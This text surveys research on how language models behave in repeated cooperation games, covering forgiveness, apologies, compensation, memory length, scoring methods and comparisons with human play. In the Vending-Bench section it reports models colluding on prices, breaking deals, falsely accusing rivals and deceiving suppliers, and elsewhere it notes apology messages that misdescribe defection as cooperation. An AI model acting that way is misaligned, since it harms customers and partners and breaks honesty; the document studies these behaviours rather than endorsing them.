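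Continuing to defect after a betrayal has a good strategic defense. GPT-4 earned 90 points by exploiting a partner who kept cooperating, whereas forgiving the partner in round two would have earned it 72. A selfish player who reasons backward from a last round known to both players should also defect. GPT-4 defected in every round even when Akata and colleagues told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, so its play did not depend on misjudging the partner.

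With a partner who always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, even though constant defection would have earned 100, so self-interest doesn't fully explain its choices. Its play was much like grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the partner defects once and then always defecting.

Refusing to forgive earned GPT-4 more points only because the scripted partner didn't retaliate. If the partner had instead played tit-for-tat and defected in the first round by mistake, a player who never forgave would have earned 10 points in round two and 5 in each of the last eight rounds, for a total of 50. A player who forgave at once would have earned 72. Even with the scripted partner, GPT-4 gained 18 points by not forgiving, while the partner lost 72.

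In a trust game, refusing to forgive is harder to defend, because an investor who stops sending money doesn't gain anything at the partner's expense. Suppose a partner returns half of the tripled sum in 90% of rounds and nothing in the rest, and the investor has a fresh $10 in each of 30 rounds. An investor who sends everything every round makes an average profit of $105, while one who stops for good after the first default averages about $33.50.

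Having other partners changes this a great deal. If the investor has four partners who are all this reliable, and drops each one after a single default, the average profit is about $95. Permanent punishment is therefore a costly habit with one good partner and a fairly cheap one with several. (For partner A, whose record was weaker, the earlier benchmark was to stop after two more betrayals.)

GPT-4 remained unforgiving under most changes to the option labels, the currency and the cover story. It did start cooperating again when Akata and colleagues added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, a hint that also makes people more forgiving. A model's response to a defection may depend more on the reason it assumes than on the defection itself, and a standard prompt doesn't give the reason.

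### Reciprocators, grudge-holders and defectors

Newer models also rarely cooperate straight after a betrayal, but they differ widely in how they treat a partner who has just cooperated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, compares 25 models from seven developers in ten cooperation games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reports how often each model cooperated in the round after its partner cooperated and in the round after its partner defected. A tit-for-tat player would have rates of 100% and 0%, while a player who ignores its partner's moves would have two equal rates.

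| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | Grudge-holder |
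| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

The models differ most clearly in whether they respond to a partner's cooperation. Almost nothing a partner does makes GPT-5 Nano cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with a partner who had just defected than with one who had just cooperated, thereby rewarding defection.

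The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less well supported. The study treats a near-zero cooperation rate after defection as a sign of grim trigger, but a tit-for-tat player also defects straight after a defection. The two strategies differ only when the partner goes back to cooperating. A tit-for-tat player then cooperates too, while a grim-trigger player keeps defecting, so it cooperates less often after its partner cooperates. The Gemini models do cooperate less often in that situation than the two Claude models, as expected of grudge-holders. But so does GPT-4.1, which the study classifies as a strict reciprocator even though it forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

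Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the last round of ten-round games, which also accounts for part of their lower rates. That alone would reduce a perfect reciprocator's rate of cooperating after its partner cooperates from 100% to 89%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 56% of last rounds. If the Gemini models treat trust games the same way, an investor paired with one might do well until the end and then lose the final investment.

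These rates also depend on which opponents the models faced. The most capable models played only against scripted strategies, and played each game once against each strategy. One of these strategies always defects, so the right response is never to forgive it. A low rate after defection may therefore reflect good judgment about unreliable partners as much as unwillingness to forgive reliable ones.

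### Making amends with actions

A partner who wants another chance can offer compensation, an apology or both. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested a kind of compensation with Gemini Pro in a Cournot game, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their combined output rises. In their version, a firm that produces x earns

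x × (15 − combined output)

If both firms produce 5 units, each earns 25 and neither can earn more by changing its output alone. If both cut output to 3.75, each earns about 28. Two copies of the model started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round, after one copy cut its output and the other followed.

The researchers then took control of one firm and, in round 6, raised its output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to a rival that produces 3.75. The model retaliated by raising its own output to 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the output of the firm they controlled to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the model went back to 3.75.

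The firm apologized by cutting its output, without sending any message. When the model produces 3.75, a firm that produces 2.5 instead of 3.75 gives up 6.25 in profit and raises the model's profit by about 4.7. The model forgave a partner that had given up profit to make amends, which is easier to justify than forgiving one that had only stopped betraying it.

Yao and colleagues show the betrayal and apology in a single run. Their cooperative prompt for another game in the paper tells the model to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. If they gave the model similar advice in this game, its quick forgiveness may reflect the prompt more than its default behavior.

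### Apologies, promises and compensation

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, separated verbal apologies from compensation. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 in a Prisoner's Dilemma with penalty points, where lower is better. In the basic version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. A lone defector gets none and the other player gets 10. Two copies of the same model took part in each trial:

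1. The researchers told both copies how the last round had gone. They chose this outcome themselves.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list.
3. Each copy saw what the other had decided and written.
4. Both chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round, and the trial ended.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise. The table shows what happened after one player defected against a cooperator and then apologized.

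| Model | Defector cooperates next | Betrayed player cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, an apology from a defector was a reliable sign that it would cooperate, yet the betrayed copy often didn't cooperate in response. A betrayed copy of Gemini defected more than half the time against an apologizer that was almost certain to cooperate. Mistral's apologies were much less reliable, and betrayed copies of Mistral rarely trusted them.

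Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46% is far above the 0.4% of rounds in which it cooperated after a defection in the April comparison. The apologies may explain some of that gap, but the payoffs also differed, the partner was another copy of Gemini instead of a scripted strategy, and the model made only one further move.

In a second experiment, a player who apologized could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. When only one player defects, a transfer of 5 points makes the two penalties equal.

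| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average transfer | Both cooperate next, with compensation | Both cooperate next, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No trials |

Compensation appeared to make a large difference for Gemini. The defector cooperated after all 30 of its apologies, but the betrayed copy cooperated in return every time it had received compensation and only 4 times out of 22 when it hadn't. With Claude, the betrayed copy returned cooperation less often when it had received compensation.

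These results don't show that compensation causes forgiveness, because the models chose when to offer it. Perhaps Gemini offered compensation mostly under payoffs that would have led the betrayed copy to cooperate anyway. To find out, the researchers would have to assign the transfers at random. The points also had no further consequences, because the trial ended after the next move.

The gap between words and actions was clearest for Mistral. When it had cooperated and its partner had defected, it still apologized, wrote that it regretted its own choice, and said it wanted to rebuild trust. In the second experiment, it then urged both players to choose "Option A", which was defection, and chose it in all 30 trials, while its partner cooperated in 21. Claude also sometimes proposed Option A as a way to cooperate.

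These messages could be attempts to manipulate the partner, or the model could have confused the two options. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't treat them as proof of deception. In several cases the model did exactly what it had announced but wrongly described that action as cooperation. Either way, an investor who relied on the wording would lose money. Similarly, the steered model in Sun and Zhang's experiments wrote forgiving explanations while making less forgiving choices.

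A model's stated reason for apologizing also poorly predicted what happened next. In trials where the prompt also described one earlier round, both players cooperated after a lone defection about 74% of the time when Claude gave "repair trust" as its reason, but only 23% of the time when Mistral did. An investor in a trust game can test an apology by sending $1, an advantage that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma don't have.

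### The memory curse

Language models playing each other often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds, even though a longer record should help an investor tell a one-off default from a habit. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play each other in four games. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, up to a limit of 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the prompt showed, from none to 80. Cooperation declined as the visible record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they called the memory curse.

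Their trust game shows the pattern for most models. The figures are the share of decisions that were cooperative.

| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3% | 93% | 99% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 51% | 45% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 51% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 45% | 25% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 38% | 40% | 39% |
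| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 29% | 15% | 9% |

Without any record of past rounds, the models hardly cooperated, since they had no way to reward or punish each other. Seeing two past rounds greatly improved results, but seeing more mostly made them worse. With 80 rounds visible, Gemma cooperated in under 10% of decisions and earned about 40% less than with two.

Some of the 18 cases are mild. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell only from 38% with a two-round record to 35% with an 80-round record. In the ten combinations without the curse, cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every record length from two rounds up.

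Liu and colleagues suggest that cooperation breaks down after an occasional defection. If the prompt shows only the last two rounds, the defection drops out after two more. If it shows the last 80, the defection and the retaliation that followed stay in the prompt for many more rounds and can keep triggering new retaliation. To test this, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the length of the prompt can't be the main cause.

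That test doesn't show that the models were using the record badly, because an investor who learns sensibly should also become more trusting when 78 good rounds replace a mixture of good and bad ones. But a live partner's defections are partly a response to the investor's own behavior, so an investor who counts them all as evidence of bad character will be too pessimistic about a partner who would cooperate if given the chance. If the partner is scripted to repay at a fixed rate, though, old rounds are as informative as new ones, and forgetting them wastes evidence.

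A further experiment paired two copies of the same model, one that saw two rounds of past play and one that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy of Llama-4-Scout with the shorter record cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. Both copies were in the same game and had seen the same recent moves, so the longer record was probably why the other copy cooperated less.

Asking the models to reason before answering often reduced their cooperation further. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in only 6.9% of trust game decisions when it wrote out its reasoning with 80 rounds visible, and in all of them when it gave only its choice. This is one of the largest effects in the study, which reports the game where each model's cooperation dropped most. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another one easier to justify.

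Forward-looking reasoning seems to protect against the curse. The models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term benefits, although they too mentioned past defections. To test whether this kind of reasoning helps, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of it from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, the trained model cooperated in 100% of trust game decisions, up from 35%.

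But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It also played against copies of itself, which were just as cooperative. A model that trusts everyone would do very well in that test, but it would do badly with partner B.

### Training that deepens the curse

*Coopshift*, published in October 2026 by some of the same researchers, examines the memory curse at three stages of training in seven families of small open models. The stages are the base model, trained to predict text; a version trained on example answers; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds, with either two or 40 past rounds visible.

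Across six games with two options, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples, and 11 points after further training. In six of the seven model families, cooperation dropped more in both trained versions than in the base model. Most of the change came from training on examples, and the extra 3 points after further training could be chance.

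A base model can avoid the curse by ignoring its partners, so "worse" needs careful interpretation here. In the public goods game, the base version of SmolLM2 contributed in at least 99.8% of decisions at every payoff setting, even when contributing lowered its payoff more. On average, training made the models more sensitive to payoffs as well as to history. A model that starts responding to bad partners will cooperate less, and some of that reduction is an improvement.

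The researchers also gave the trained models a public goods decision, with or without a record of past rounds, and told them it was the final round. In a final round, keeping the money earns more whatever the others did before, so the record shouldn't matter to a player who only wants points. Showing it still lowered contributions by 12 to 16 percentage points on average, though the effect varied greatly between model families. The models seem to have reacted to past behavior even though there were no later rounds in which reacting could benefit them.

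In one version of the two-partner trust game in *Coopshift*, where the investor must keep or invest all 10 points, an investment gives each partner 15 points, and each can return 7 or keep everything:

| Outcome | Investor | First partner | Second partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor keeps the money | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both partners return 7 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the first returns 7 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
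| Neither returns anything | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The amount a partner can return varies between 6 and 9 points across versions, so a single betrayal always leaves the investor with a loss. Even if the first partner in the table always repays, the investor needs the second to repay at least 43% of the time to break even. In a split allocation, the investor would send everything to the first partner, but here it can't stop funding the unreliable partner without giving up on the reliable one.

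With 40 rounds visible, both trained versions cooperated less in this game than the base models did on average. The score counts all three players equally, so two thirds of it comes from the partners' decisions. A low score could mean that the investor stopped trusting good partners, that the partners stopped repaying, or both. The game is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat one good partner and one bad one.

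### Broken price agreements

In a market, a betrayed player can retaliate by changing its prices. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Models in the Arena made price agreements with their rivals. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 of these agreements, OpenAI's model broke two, and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, which draws on Andon Labs' report.

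An agreement of this kind is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a strong temptation to defect. Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost $1.50 to stock. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. If three machines had been sharing the customers equally, winning every customer would nearly triple Sol's profit, even at a cent less per bottle.

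Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus matched the price of $2.14. Sol, which had broken their agreement first, then complained to the simulated management that Opus had broken it, and asked for Opus to be fined or disqualified. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them, so the only punishment that worked was a lower price.

Opus's 11 breaches happened over six games, so it must have broken at least two agreements in one of them. Either its rivals made a new deal after an earlier betrayal, or Opus had more than one deal in place. Making new deals may have been sensible, because a price agreement can be profitable for a few days even with an unreliable partner. The rivals also had less choice than an investor with several partners, because they couldn't move away from the machine next door.

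This is looser evidence than the controlled games provide. The models knew they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the results more as individual observations than as a firm ranking of the models. Reliability also has a different value here, because keeping a price agreement helps the sellers at their customers' expense. According to TechRepublic, Opus recognized at one point that price-fixing might be illegal.

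Unlike earlier models, the three in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) did not collude with their rivals in four Arena games, but they did deceive their suppliers. Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

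## How play is scored and compared with human play

Researchers can score an investor by how much more it sends to reliable partners than to unreliable ones, how concentrated its investments are, how much it earns, or how quickly it reacts when a partner changes. An investor can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, and none of them shows whether it plays like a person.

The invented record below covers eight rounds in which an investor splits money between two partners. The investor gets a new $10 each round and sees what both partners return. Partner F returns half of the tripled sum in rounds 1 to 4 and nothing afterwards. Partner G does the opposite.

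| Round | Sent to F | Sent to G | Kept | Who repays | Total at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $4 | $2 | F | $8.00 |
| 2 | $6 | $2 | $2 | F | $11.00 |
| 3 | $8 | $1 | $1 | F | $13.00 |
| 4 | $8 | $1 | $1 | F | $13.00 |
| 5 | $8 | $1 | $1 | G | $2.50 |
| 6 | $5 | $3 | $2 | G | $6.50 |
| 7 | $2 | $6 | $2 | G | $11.00 |
| 8 | $1 | $8 | $1 | G | $13.00 |

### Four measures on one record

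The difference in investment is what the investor sends to the partner who is currently repaying, minus what it sends to the other. It is $0 in round 1, $7 in round 4 and −$7 in round 5, and it averages $2.50. Researchers need to calculate it round by round because F and G are equally reliable over the whole game, so the investor's overall averages of $5.25 to F and $3.25 to G would look like favoritism.

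With two partners, concentration can be measured as the favorite's share of the money sent. In one game, this share rises from 50% in round 1 to 89% in round 4 and averages 77% across rounds. Calculating it from whole-game totals gives only 62%, because the investor changes favorites halfway through. With more partners, the sum of the squared shares works better, because the largest share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. For example, the largest share is 40% in both a 40%, 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% split and a 40%, 40%, 20%, 0%, 0% split, but the sums of squares are 0.25 and 0.36.

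The investor finishes with $78. Someone who knew the script would have sent $10 to the right partner every round and finished with $120, so the loss against the best division is $42. An investor who never sent anything would have finished with $80, which is $2 more than this investor.

Judging play by hindsight is harsh, since nobody could have known in round 5 that the partners were about to swap. A fairer standard is the result of a simple rule. An investor who starts by sending each partner $5, then always sends $9 to whichever partner repaid most recently and $1 to the other, finishes with $90.

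Scores are also easier to interpret after subtracting what the investor could have had by keeping everything. An investor who finishes with $78 out of a possible $120 has 65% of the maximum, but that is $2 less than the $80 from keeping everything, or −5% of the $40 that trust could have added.

When partners repay at random, the loss should be calculated from their repayment probabilities, not from what they actually repaid. An investor who sends $10 to a partner with a 20% chance of repaying ends the round with $15 if the partner repays, but that division is worth $3 on average.

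Speed of change is the number of results an investor sees from the partners' new behavior before it sends more to the newly reliable partner. Here it is two, because the investor still favors F in round 6 and switches in round 7.

The next table shows the scores of four other investors with the same partners. The two that follow the last result start with an equal split of $5 each or $1 each.

| Investor | Average difference | Favorite's share | Lost against the best division | Results needed to switch |
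|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the record | $2.50 | 77% | $42 | 2 |
| $9 to whoever repaid last, $1 to the other | $5.00 | 85% | $30 | 1 |
| $3 to whoever repaid last, $1 to the other | $1.25 | 72% | $40 | 1 |
| $5 to each, every round | $0 | 50% | $60 | Never |
| $10 to F, every round | $0 | 100% | $60 | Never |

The equal splitter and the investor who is loyal to F get the same score on three measures but opposite scores on concentration, so concentration is hard to interpret without knowing who got the money. The $3 investor shows half the difference that the investor in the record shows, but it loses less because it risks less while it is wrong.

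Switching quickly isn't always good either. It works here because F and G are perfectly regular apart from one change. With a partner who repays 80% of the time, the $9 rule would move most of the money away after every one-off default.

### Betrayal rates and the length of the game

*Interactive Benchmarks* (March 2026) adds a measure of the player's own reliability. Six models played one another in its repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players get 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other loses 1. The betrayal rate is the share of rounds in which a player defects right after its opponent has cooperated:

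betrayal rate = defections after the opponent cooperated / all moves after the opponent cooperated

This formula can give the higher betrayal rate to the player that was betrayed first. The paper prints ten sample matches between a Gemini and a DeepSeek model. In five of them, both cooperated throughout. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in the first round while Gemini cooperated, and cooperation broke down. Applying the formula to all ten matches gives Gemini a betrayal rate of 14% (4 of 29 moves) and DeepSeek one of 10% (3 of 30). The formula doesn't count DeepSeek's opening defections because no move came before them. When DeepSeek later tried cooperating, Gemini was usually still retaliating, and the formula counts that retaliation as betrayal.

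In the full tournament, Qwen3-Max averaged 1.87 points per round and GPT-5 mini averaged 1.84. They were the only models to beat both grim trigger (1.81) and tit-for-tat (1.78). DeepSeek-V3.2 came last with 1.65. Steady cooperation earns 2 points per round, so all the scores fall within a fairly narrow range.

The models' ranking also changed noticeably with the expected length of the game, which the researchers varied from 3.3 to 20 rounds. If each round has a probability d of being followed by another, the expected length is 1/(1 − d) rounds. Most models scored best when it was about 13.3 rounds.

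Self-interest alone doesn't explain this. By the same calculation as for grim trigger in the trust game, cooperation is in a player's interest whenever d is at least one third, and the lowest value tested was 0.70. The researchers suggest that short games leave too little time for cooperation to settle and that long ones become unstable. Longer games also produce longer records, which reduced cooperation in many of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Whatever the cause, a ranking from a single game length is weak evidence about which model is the better player.

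### What models report and what they send

Asking a model how it would play takes less work than running the game. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers match the play, using two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, all now old models. The researchers asked each model how traits such as age or openness affect a person's trust. The model then played one round as the investor in the role of 50 invented characters, and the researchers compared its ranking of age groups, for example, with the amounts it had sent.

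A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are reversed. The median correlation over nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. All three models predicted the effect of openness correctly but got the effect of education partly or mostly backwards. Explaining the game before asking didn't help. When the researchers asked for dollar amounts, the models greatly overestimated how much a trait would matter.

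These correlations are crude. Citizenship has only two levels, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. With 50 characters in total, there are few at each level of the other traits.

The researchers also reminded each model of its stated beliefs before it played. The match improved from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but it fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma.

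In a repeated game, the models forecast their own offers up to six rounds ahead. They were told that the scripted partner would return a fixed $1, $3 or $5, or everything it had if it had less. In most cases, the errors were larger for rounds further ahead. Mannekote and colleagues think models that reason at length might be more consistent, but they didn't test any.

A model can be consistent and still play badly. These partners return a fixed sum however much they receive, so an investor who understood the rule would never send more than $2. A model that forecast $5 and then sent $5 every round would get a perfect score for consistency but waste money each time.

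Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared reported trust with two kinds of behavior. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, also old models. In each trial they first tried to make one copy of a model trust another, by one of 24 methods. Some were friendly chats, some were prewritten conversations, and some were instructions describing a long collaboration. They then measured trust in three ways:

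- an 18-question psychological scale, designed for couples, on whether the other is dependable, predictable and worthy of faith
- 36 investment prompts with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000
- whether the model changed its answer to a contested question when the other copy argued against it.

The two persuasion tasks agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88. Correlations among the investment budgets were lower, from 0.18 to 0.52. Every correlation between the questionnaire and the investments was negative, from −0.04 to −0.54. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about their trust in each other may be misleading.

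The correlations are calculated across the 24 methods, with the three models averaged. The −0.54 therefore means that the methods that raised reported faith the most tended to raise investment the least, not that models that report more trust invest less. Even so, a company that wants to know whether its agent trusts a supplier should look at how much the agent sends.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

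An investor who sends money to a bad partner may be generous or may have made a mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates generosity and error together.

The researchers' model has two parts. The first describes what the player wants, using weights on the player's own money, the other player's money, the gap between them, and an environmental outcome built into the games. The second describes how the player falls short of its best choice. It covers how consistently the player picks better actions, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random.

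At the center is a rule that makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Suppose an investor who cares only about money can either send everything to partner A, which leaves it with $11.25 on average, or split equally between A and B, which leaves it with $7.50. The researchers divide these amounts by the $10 endowment, giving values of 1.125 and 0.75. If β is 4, the investor sends everything to A 82% of the time, or 79% if it also chooses at random in one round out of ten. If β is 20 and it has no such random rounds, it nearly always sends everything to A. Someone who assumed that the investor never makes mistakes would have to attribute the equal splits to some concern for B.

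Varying the stakes and repeating the same situation help to tell these explanations apart. Mistakes should become rarer as the stakes rise and should appear in only some of the repeats, while a real wish to be fair to B should appear in all of them. For each of three two-player games, the researchers created 500 scenarios with different stakes and ran 100 of them ten times each. The games were social dilemmas about shared resources and contributions, not trust games. The players were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

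The same models also took 15 tests of one-off choices, mostly about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. Without any instructions about what to value, all three gave the other player's money about as much weight as their own in these tests. In the games, they gave it almost none. The gap persisted in the last round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it.

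Researchers can use a dictator game to measure an investor's generosity, then subtract it from what the investor sends in a trust game. If models are more generous in one-off tests than in games, the subtraction will remove too much.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value. They predicted unseen choices better when they estimated the models' preferences and mistakes together than when they assumed perfect play or when they assumed that the models' preferences exactly matched the instructions. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as knowing the instructions and assuming perfect play.

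The data still don't always show whether a low contribution comes from selfishness, short planning or heavy discounting. The researchers told the models the partner's rule, which ruled out mistaken expectations about the partner as another explanation. In a trust game with hidden repayment rates, an investor who expects too little from a partner would look selfish in this analysis. Including the investor's own forecasts in the fit would help distinguish low expectations from selfishness.

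### Resembling people and allocating well

A model can play like a person and still divide money badly. People send a fair amount to partners who rarely repay, so a model that copied them perfectly would lose money in the same way. Social scientists simulating an experiment need the model to reproduce those losses, while a company choosing an agent to pay its suppliers would want one that avoids them.

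Comparing only averages can also overstate how closely agents resemble people. An investor who sends $5 to every partner in every round matches the typical human offer without learning anything about them. Yan and colleagues set a stricter standard by comparing whole distributions. The human return rates they use have a standard deviation of 11.4 points, but these rates come from a meta-analysis, which normally combines the averages of whole experiments, so individual partners probably vary more.

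*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares nine open models with people at several levels. The people had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in networks of about 600. Each player had a handful of neighbors and made one choice per round that applied to all of them. For each neighbor, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 if only the player defected, and 0 otherwise.

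The nine models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers continued with a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human average, so its later agreement with people on averages is partly due to that choice. Like people, its copies cooperated less after the early rounds and then settled at a stable level.

The individual players were much less humanlike. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, while the copies of Llama 4 cooperated in 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. On a network where some players had many more neighbors than others, hypothetical players who all cooperated at random with the same probability came closer to the human spread than the model did.

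The copies also reacted to their neighbors differently than people did. On the grid, the chance that a player who had just cooperated would cooperate again differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random cut this difference to 25 points. Human play may well include some random choices, but they don't account for the remaining difference.

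Gao and Raffo tested whether models react to a change of circumstances as people do. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner, about twice as often as with changing partners. Of the five small open models, only Gemma also cooperated clearly less with changing partners, falling from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

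Most of the models also earned more than people. With a fixed partner, Qwen made 300 points in 100 rounds, while people averaged 212. Qwen earned this by cooperating every time with an opponent who did the same, and the same play would have earned nothing against someone who always defects. With changing partners, who could not retaliate, Qwen again made 300, although defecting every time would have made 400. High earnings in such a game may depend more on the partner than on the player's judgment. The researchers appear to have run each model once per version, so small differences like Gemma's could be chance.

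A fixed rule can resemble people better than a language model does. In the public goods game that Bin Tareaf used, people's contributions decline over the rounds. Of eleven language models, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. The contributions of a simple program that contributes when others do fell from 48% of its endowment to 7%, much as people's do.

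### Wording, familiar games and imaginary money

Dong and colleagues found that rewording a trust game can change a model's first offer. Wording also matters in longer tasks. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a trading agent received messages from a counterparty, the bank UBS, asking it to trade in the bank's direction. The agent went along with 5% of the requests when the wording was neutral, 18% when the messages offered credit, 25% when they stressed losses and 33% when they used blame.

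Scoring only the difference between offers to good and bad partners cancels out a wording that raises every offer by $2. But a wording can also change how a model responds to the evidence about a partner, so experimenters have to repeat the whole comparison under each wording. Kumar and colleagues showed models the same ten good exchanges under different descriptions of the partner. Models trained on descriptions of exploitative users sent $7.30 to a generic person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant, while models trained on helpful descriptions sent about $8.60 to both.

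Models' training data also includes descriptions of these games. One prompt used by Dong and colleagues opens with the words "Standard trust-game experiment", which could lead the model to recall what people usually do. A model could probably also recognize the "Banker" version in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*.

Researchers usually try to keep a model from identifying the game by using neutral labels. Both Ferraz de Arruda's team and Gao and Raffo replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with colors, and the models still didn't play like people. But the payoffs stay the same, and a model may identify the game from those. Scores based on how well a model tells newly invented partners apart are safer, because its training data can't reveal which of four such partners repays 90% of the time. First offers are less safe because the training data may include the finding that partners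 return a little over a third on average.

The money in these experiments is almost always imaginary, and nothing happens to a model that loses it. This weakens comparisons with people who were paid according to their results. Models do still respond to the amounts in the prompt. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, the three models invested an average of 71% of a $10 budget and 60% of a $100,000 one before any attempt to build trust.

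The fact that a model isn't playing with its own money matters less for judging how well it allocates. An agent that pays suppliers isn't spending its own money either, and a prompt can state the goal it should pursue. It is still unknown whether a model handles a company's funds as carefully as ten dollars in a prompt.

### Repeated runs and scripted partners

Running one model a hundred times measures that model's habits more precisely, but it doesn't show how much investors differ from one another, as testing a hundred participants would. Giving each run a character to play adds some variety, but the researcher chooses the characters. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried three personas, and separately gave each copy a randomly chosen level of randomness in its answers. Neither changed the results much.

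Decisions within a run aren't independent either. If a study has n decisions in runs of m, and decisions in the same run have a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Each wording in *A Push Down the Mountain* had 60 decisions, from ten runs of six. With a correlation of 0.5, that would amount to about 17. The study allows for this by resampling whole runs when it calculates its margins of error. For claims about language models in general, the number that counts is how many different models took part.

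Scripted partners don't react to the investor as suppliers or other agents would. The models that Abels and colleagues studied were given the script, and the researchers note that play with unknown or adaptive partners remains untested. Live partners also pose a problem, because a model's score then depends on which partners it meets, as it did in the tournament.

To measure a model's influence on its partner, an experimenter can have the same live partner play once with the model and once with a program that sends $5 every round. If the partner returns a larger share to the model, the model has probably influenced the partner. Games in which the partner follows a fixed script can't show this influence.
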